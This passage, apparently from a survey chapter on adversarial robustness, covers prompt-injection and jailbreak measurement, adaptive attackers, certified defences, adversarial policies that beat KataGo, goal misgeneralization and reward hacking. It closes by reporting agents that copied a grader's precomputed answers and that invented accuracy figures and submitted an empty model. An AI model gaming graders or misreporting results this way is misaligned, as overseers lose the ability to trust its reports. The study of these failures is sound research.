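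An evaluator can estimate s and f from hand-checked examples and solve the equation for a. But when successful attacks are rare, the result depends heavily on f. In this example, estimating f as 2.5% instead of 2% gives a corrected rate of 0.4%, less than half the true value. Missed successes make a model look safer than it is.

For prompt injections, a program can often check whether the agent carried out the harmful action, as in Anthropic's browser test. Jailbreaks are harder to grade because someone has to judge whether an answer would really help a person do harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the number of attempts, the grader and the defences in place. A success rate is therefore almost meaningless if it is published without these details.

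### Prompt-injection results from 2026

Gray Swan has provided the most widely shared test. It runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one that it organised with government institutes and several developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Gray Swan then collects attacks that work on many models into a fixed benchmark. The attacks are meant to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money during coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks.

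The table shows the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the benchmark's scenarios. The July figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

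| Source | Attacks in the set | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | An earlier set | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Anthropic | 1,804 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| OpenAI | 1,810 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| iAfrica | Not stated | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

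Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two cards it appears in. Between those cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and changed the test so that some requests went to an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose between the sets. Differences of a few points between cards are therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another, though the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron is far too large to be explained by changes in the test.

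Even within one set, the comparison is not entirely fair. Attacks written against a particular model tend to work best on that model, so Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions. The safeguards also differ. Anthropic's models ran with their usual blocking classifiers but without protections specific to prompt injection, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

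OpenAI also ran its own automated attacker, and the share of queries on which the model resisted indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A failure rate of 0.21% would give about a 19% chance of at least one successful attack in 100 independent queries. OpenAI also trains its models with this kind of attacker, so part of the improvement may be specific to that kind of attacker.

### Attackers that adapt

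A fixed set of attacks is a weak test for language models, as it is for image classifiers, because none of the attacks were designed for the system under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks overcame all 12 published defences it tested, with success rates above 90% for most. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

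Anthropic's card includes a stronger test with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on 40 coding scenarios and then runs 200 times on each. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but none succeeded in nine of the scenarios. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally difficult, Shade would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40.

Gray Swan then trained a new version of the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate was 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5, where the first version had reached only 2.68%. Opus 5 had looked more robust than Fable 5.1 until the attacker changed, so a low success rate shows only that one attacker failed. Anthropic considers the test very permissive, since real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact task, and they risk detection when they try repeatedly.

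The results for Fable 5.1 are partly results for another model, because a classifier that detects dangerous cybersecurity content sent about 64% of the requests in the second test to the older Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but those 2,826 requests are not a fair sample, because the classifier may have diverted the most effective attacks.

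Extra safeguards help more in some settings than in others. Probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions reduced the second attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In a browser test with 110 environments and ten attempts each, the success rate was 2.64% without safeguards and zero with the probes and a filter on the agent's actions. The attacks in that test had been developed against an older model and were not adapted to Fable 5.1.

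The success of attacks also depends heavily on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

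Jailbreak tests use similar measures. OpenAI counts a model as successful at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak a model reliably. Measuring cost removes the need to choose a fixed number of attempts, but the cost falls whenever someone finds a cheaper method.

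### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

Larger models are not reliably more consistent when a prompt is harmlessly reworded. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites results for Llama-2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, even though average performance improved.

Evidence on whether larger models resist attacks better is mixed. Howe and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, resisted prompt injection best among them, but barely better than the previous generation's GPT-5.5. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size, because developers do not publish the sizes of these models and newer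 models get more training against attacks.

Reasoning is easier to study because a tester can switch it on and off in the same model. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving a model more computation before it answered made many attacks less successful, with some exceptions. In Anthropic's tests with Shade, without the probes, reasoning made attacks less successful in some cases and more successful in others. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

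| Test | Opus 5, reasoning | Opus 5, no reasoning | Sonnet 5, reasoning | Sonnet 5, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, second attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Attacks succeeded less often with reasoning in four of the six comparisons. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, so one or two of them can decide the result. Sonnet 5, the less capable model, was more robust than Opus 5 in coding but mostly less robust in computer use. The classifier confounds this coding comparison too, because in the first test it sent 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8 and none of Sonnet 5's.

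Similar comparisons in earlier cards are unreliable. Gray Swan found that reasoning was still on in its runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed.

### What certificates for text cover

Certificates for text cover only an exactly defined subset of the changes that preserve meaning. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues gave every word a list of permitted substitutes, computed the range of numbers each list could produce, and used interval bounds to cover all combinations at once. Networks trained with these bounds classified 75% of film reviews correctly under the worst substitutions found, compared with 8% for networks with ordinary training. The guarantee does not cover changes to sentence structure or substitutes missing from the lists.

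Another method adapts randomized smoothing by classifying many copies of a text, each with most of its words hidden, and taking a majority vote. If each copy shows 10 words of a 100-word text and an adversary replaces any three words, about 27% of the copies show at least one replaced word. A label that originally had more than 77% of the votes keeps its majority even if the vote on every affected copy changes. With seven replaced words, more than half of the copies are affected, so this argument can no longer certify any text.

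The replacements can be any words, so "terrible" can replace "wonderful". The certificate guarantees an unchanged answer even when the replacements reverse the meaning. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters found the same problem with altered images.

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defense against jailbreaks in which an adversary adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request. A safety filter checks the full text and every version with between one and d tokens removed from the end, and the system refuses if any version looks harmful. One of these versions must be the original request, so the added text cannot hide a request that the filter would otherwise catch. For d = 20, this takes 21 checks. If the adversary can insert tokens anywhere, a 100-token prompt with up to three insertions needs 166,751 checks. More checks also make the system more likely to refuse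 a harmless request by mistake, and the guarantee does not apply if the adversary rephrases the request.

None of these sets comes close to covering everything an outsider might write. A guarantee against prompt injection can instead limit what the text can cause. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's sequence of actions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, and restricts where data from that material can go. Instructions in an email then cannot add an action to the plan. The email can still mislead the model, for example by giving a false date for a meeting, because the guarantee covers the agent's actions and data flows, not the truth of what it reads.

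## Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the position and speed of a car. The agent observes the state, picks an action a according to its policy π, and receives a numerical reward r, and its action helps determine the next state. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run, or episode, usually with less weight on later rewards:

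r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Unlike a classifier's error on one image, which does not affect the next image, an agent's error affects later steps, because a changed observation can change the action, and the action changes every later state. If an attack makes an agent choose wrongly in 1% of steps, and any wrong choice causes a crash, the agent completes 37% of episodes that last 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 that last 1,000.

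The harm an agent's error does depends on where it happens. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open country, the agent can recover even when an adversary hides nearly everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) compares a narrow bridge with a longer, wider one, which an agent should take if it expects fog. Robustness for an agent can therefore mean choosing a safer route, as well as reacting in the same way to similar observations.

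### Attacks on what the agent observes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised the first kind of attack as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent another state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), for example all states within the error of a position sensor. The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment moves on from s. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state satisfies

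V(s) = min E[ r + γV(s′) ], where the minimum runs over every ŝ in B(s).

The action in this formula comes from π(ŝ), and the next state s′ follows from the true state s and that action. Repeatedly applying the formula to an initial guess converges to the right values if the states are few enough to list.

The best policy without an adversary can become the worst when an adversary alters what the agent observes. Suppose an agent is in room A or room B at each step, and only the left button gives a reward of 1 in room A and only the right button does in room B. An agent that reads the room's label gets 1 per step, but an adversary who swaps the labels reduces this to 0. An agent that ignores the label and tosses a coin gets 0.5 per step on average, whatever the adversary does. Zhang and colleagues used a similar example to prove that the best policy under such attacks may have to be random.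 They also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state, because protecting the return from one state lowers the return from another.

Their bound on the damage shows how quickly small changes can add up. If no permitted observation changes the probability of any set of actions by more than D, the loss of return is at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · D · (the largest possible reward in absolute value).

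With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound multiplies D by 182. The return cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 5.5%. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 19,802 and the maximum return is 100, so D must be below about 0.5%. The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee for a far-sighted agent, but it led Zhang and colleagues to add a training penalty for actions that change when the observation changes slightly.

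Early experiments used Atari video games. In 2017, Huang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to the screen images that game-playing agents receive, and the agents' scores dropped sharply. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, an early attempt at adversarial training raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5, according to Zhang and colleagues. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed did better, but Nakanishi and colleagues note that it was not robust enough against stronger attacks.

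In stronger attacks, the adversary plans ahead. A fixed agent is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary can also use reinforcement learning, with the agent's losses as its reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses such an adversary. Training the agent and the adversary alternately makes the agent more robust but takes twice as many interactions with the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra interactions by working out the adversary's best choices from the agent's estimates of future reward.

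### Attacks on the environment and on the available actions

In an attack on the dynamics, the agent sees the true state but the environment responds differently than it did in training. For example, a robot's arm may be heavier or the floor more slippery. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained agents together with an opponent that disturbed their movements, and the agents coped better with changes in mass and friction.

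An adversary that is too strong is useless for training, because an agent that can never succeed gets no signal about how to improve. In a small grid world, Schott and colleagues found that planning for the worst case made the agent avoid the path to the goal altogether. They therefore limit each attack so that the agent can still achieve the worst-case return plus a chosen share α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. If the best return is 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 guarantees that the agent can still achieve at least 44.

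An adversary can also attack an agent by removing some of the actions available to it. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests this in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. Removing actions at random lowered a trained player's average result from −0.13 to −0.89, while removing actions chosen by an adversary lowered it to −1.89, a drop 2.3 times as large.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

For attacks with a budget ε, researchers plot the agent's return against ε, as they plot robust accuracy for classifiers. They often summarise the curve by the area under it, scaled so that 1 means no loss of return.

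*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with 600 episodes each. The agents were trained with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) and either landed a simulated spacecraft or drove on a simulated highway. The table shows some of the scores, for attack budgets up to 0.05. Of the defences, smoothing averages the last three observations, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked clean.

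| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, one step | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, one step | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, one step | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.153 |

Scores can be negative because a crash landing earns a negative return. The detector did far more harm than the attacks in three of these four cases. Mohan and colleagues recommend smoothing as a consistently strong defense, but it nearly halved the score of the highway SAC agent, which the attacks had not hurt.

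The high scores are not good evidence of robustness. The PPO highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence, which suggests that its actions barely depend on what it observes. The PPO lander performed poorly even without attacks, and attacks raised its score as high as 1.471. The attacks also increase an error measure at each step without planning ahead to minimise return, and they do not account for the defence, so an adaptive adversary could probably do more damage.

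*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks by attacking their camera images. These agents learn a *world model*, an internal simulation that predicts the results of their actions. On the ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which involve balancing, walking and reaching, the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.819 under random noise and between 0.350 and 0.421 under the five optimised attacks. An attack that lowered the agent's estimate of future reward did the most harm in 32 of the 80 pairings of agent and task, compared with 12 for an attack that pushed the agent's actions away from its normal ones.

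They also varied the timing on four of the tasks. These are R2-Dreamer's scores under the attack on estimated reward:

| Images attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.442 |
| First half of the episode | 0.678 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.737 |
| Every second image | 0.678 |
| Every fourth image | 0.890 |
| Every sixth image | 0.940 |

Clean images seem to let the agent correct its internal representation of the world if they arrive often enough. The researchers attribute the greater harm of early attacks to the agent's memory, which carries errors forward. That may be right, but early attacks may also do more harm because a robot that falls over early loses reward for the rest of the episode, even if its memory is perfect.

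Compressing or filtering the images recovered part of the lost performance. Much of this benefit disappeared when attackers accounted for the filter, as happened with the image classifiers that relied on masked gradients.

### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

An adversary may simply be another player, with no control over observations or dynamics. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues showed that such *adversarial policies* could defeat simulated robots, though the robots were not especially skilled. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

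In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of positions it examines per move, called *visits*, measures the search effort.

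The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through them. The network stayed fixed while they trained against it. Their training worked as follows:

1. A new network with random weights plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
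3. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version or one that searches more.

The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, yet it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers easily fixed this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass in such positions, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

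They then repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, equivalent to 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

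Amateurs easily beat the adversarial policy, but it defeats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. The policy gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

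The same adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against such programs. People transferred the method much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

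### Three defences and new attackers

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against an updated network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the way convolutions combine neighbouring points. They trained new attackers against each of the resulting programs. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536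 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
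| | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table are variants of the ring attack. They differ in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on without learning what they had in common.

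The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker against the nine-round defence almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more, but that attacker was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less compute.

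The transformer result makes convolutions an unlikely cause of the vulnerability. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutions with a transformer, and Tseng and colleagues report that this design handles ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but is still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against its own style of play may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

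If so, training against a varied population of opponents should help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in the fighting game Street Fighter. Population methods produced agents that were harder to exploit than an agent trained by single-player methods, but a newly trained opponent still beat each of them more than half the time. This shows that the agents played imperfectly, but it does not show that they had a weakness as severe as KataGo's. Other researchers are trying to make weaknesses easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to search for situations in which an agent plays badly without using gradients or a trained opponent.

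### What the Go results show

An agent's average strength is poor evidence of its worst-case strength. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, yet it loses to an adversarial program that amateurs can beat. Robustness should also be relatively easy to achieve in Go, because the rules limit the possible moves and a program that learns by playing against itself has faced an opponent in every practice game.

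The attackers could query an exact, unchanging copy of KataGo without limit, and they had thousands of days of processor time. Few real attackers have all of this. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that anyone can query a program this way if it is free to download or is sold to run on the buyer's computer. The attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never trained against, and a person could carry it out from memory.

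The reply is convincing about using the attack but less so about finding it. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their search found them. Keeping a system private may therefore delay discovery, but an attack found on a similar public system can still transfer to it. Neither team tested the defence implied by the objection, a program that keeps learning while an attacker probes it.

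### Certificates for a whole episode

A simple way to certify an agent is to prove at every step that no permitted change to the observation alters its action, so the return cannot change either. But the guarantee fails if even one step is unproved. If the proof succeeds at each step with 99% probability, independently of the others, only 13% of 200-step episodes are fully covered. The method also treats all steps alike, although in Pong it hardly matters what the agent does while the ball is moving away.

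Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. They adapt randomized smoothing by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation. The adversary has one budget B for the whole episode, which limits the ℓ2 length of all its changes taken together, and can spend it whenever it likes. If the agent reaches some return with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

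Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

The formula is the same as for a smoothed classifier, but the proof is harder because the adversary can watch how the agent responds to noise in early steps and choose later changes accordingly. The attack is therefore no longer just a fixed shift of the noise distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that this ability to adapt does not weaken the guarantee. In the worst environment consistent with p, the adversary does best by using the entire budget on the first observation. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, the return they could guarantee was higher than the return of undefended agents under an actual attack.

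The guarantee weakens over long episodes if the adversary can make a change of the same size at every step. Changes of ℓ2 length ε in each of T steps have a total length of ε√T. Suppose that σ = 0.2, ε = 0.05, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time without an attack:

| Steps | Total budget B | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2 | 74% |
| 64 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.04% |

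More noise would restore the guarantee, but its standard deviation σ would have to grow with √T. That much noise would obscure most of the agent's surroundings, so the agent would earn little reward and the guaranteed reward would also be low.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September 2026, extend these bounds to users who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They build on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which bounds the average return by optimisation. Their measure is

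(1/β) log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β below zero.

For small β, this is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times its variance. To bound it, they find its worst value over all distributions of episodes close enough to the normal one, a set that includes every distribution the adversary can cause. They estimate this bound from sampled episodes with 99% confidence.

In all three test problems, the guaranteed value fell or stayed level as the budget grew. Agents trained to be cautious generally had better guarantees, especially at large budgets, but too much caution reversed the gain. In one problem, the agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out. A cautious agent repairs it earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the machine's condition is less likely to make the agent wait too long.

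Li and colleagues assume that the adversary changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof supports this assumption for ℓ2 budgets, and also for ℓ1 budgets, because a change's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length. Li and colleagues test only these two norms, but they state their method for others too, and the assumption can fail for those. Under the ℓ4 norm, for example, an adversary who spreads the budget over 16 steps can make changes whose total ℓ2 length is twice what the same budget allows in one step.

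These certificates cover only bounded differences between an agent's observation and the true state, so they would not cover the attack on KataGo, which received the correct board position.

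## Reward hacking and wrongly learned goals

An agent can learn the wrong behavior without any attacker, because training itself searches for whatever scores well. Suppose an agent learning to repair software deletes the failing test instead in one attempt out of a thousand. If the grading program counts this as a success, training makes the deletion more frequent, just as it would a real repair. When real repairs are rare, the agent can end up deleting tests more often than it repairs the software.

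Reward hacking happens when a faulty reward lets an agent score well without doing what its designers wanted. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal, can happen even when the reward is sound. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward does not determine which one the agent learns, and the difference shows only when conditions change. A reward hacker scores well on the training reward, while an agent with a wrongly learned goal scores poorly on it in the new conditions. An incompetent agent also scores poorly, but it gets stuck or acts aimlessly, whereas an agent with a wrongly learned goal pursues that goal efficiently, for example by travelling directly to the wrong place.

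### A coin that always lay at the end

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets low reward because it appears to optimise a different reward from the one it was trained on. They call the training reward R the intended objective and the other reward R′ the behavioural objective.

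Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but in training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as going for the coin, much as bird and background usually matched in Waterbirds.

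They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of the levels made the agents much less likely to run past it at test time, and moving it in more levels helped further. The agents had little reward to gain from seeking the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it half the time in those levels, it loses only 1% of the total reward when 2% of the levels have a moved coin.

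A little variety in training does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Telling which goal an agent has learned

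A success rate can be a poor guide to the goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent, and it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That looks like partial success until one compares it with a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right, which got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may just mean that it was better at avoiding hazards. Watching it was more informative: in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Armstrong and colleagues' own method reached 71.70% after a person chose between two candidate goals, but the algorithm is proprietary.)

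The best evidence of which goal an agent has learned comes from situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which rules out the wall as its goal.

The training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and its critic therefore learned different wrong goals in the same training run. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

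Sometimes the training reward does not determine which goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects.

They also give a formal test for separating a wrong goal from incompetence. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. They calculate how probable τ is for an agent that pursues some goal R, and how probable it is for a "device" d, a fixed rule with no goal, averaging over the possibilities in each case:

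p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d),

where η is the weight that each goal or rule has in advance. If the reward at test is low but p_agent is higher on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point had a probability of about 7%.

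If two goals make a system's training behaviour equally probable, observing that behaviour leaves the odds between them unchanged, so it cannot show which goal the system learned. Comparing goals this way is hard outside small examples because it requires a sensible prior probability for every possible goal, and Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

### When the reward ranks behaviour wrongly

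For reward hacking, the definition needs two scores. Let J(π) be the expected total of the reward that the agent receives under policy π, and J*(π) the expected total of what the designers really want. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues called a reward hackable if there are two policies with

J(π₁) > J(π₂) but J*(π₁) < J*(π₂).

Moving from π₂ to π₁ then raises the measured reward but makes the real result worse. They also proved that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, such a change is possible for every imperfect reward except trivial ones, such as a reward that never varies. The definition requires only that such a change exist, so a particular training run may never find it.

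In a famous early case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never completed the course, but it scored higher than human players on average.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of simple grid worlds from 2017, including one modelled on this race. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The models saw the grid and the available actions but no description of the objective.

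| Grid world | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

Çağatan and Zhao read these results as reward hacking that appears without any training on the task. I think several look more like confusion. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single rewarded tile, but Qwen completed laps and did better on both scores, so stepping back and forth was a poor way to earn even the observed reward. In Absent Supervisor, the models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there to penalise it, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence.

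An agent can also score well because it misunderstands its environment. In the Safe Interruptibility environment, where the hidden score rewards an agent for not resisting shutdown, Qwen did well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

Their training experiments are closer to the definition. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models settled on the first strategy that earned reward, so they never discovered the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix this.

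### A benchmark with loopholes left open

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on more realistic work. Its four families of tasks are processing data, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which an agent can do separately or in chains. Every task has an honest solution, but the workspace also contains material that makes cheating possible, which Thaman says is common in public benchmarks.

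In one task, the agent has to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and found that the script never opened the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

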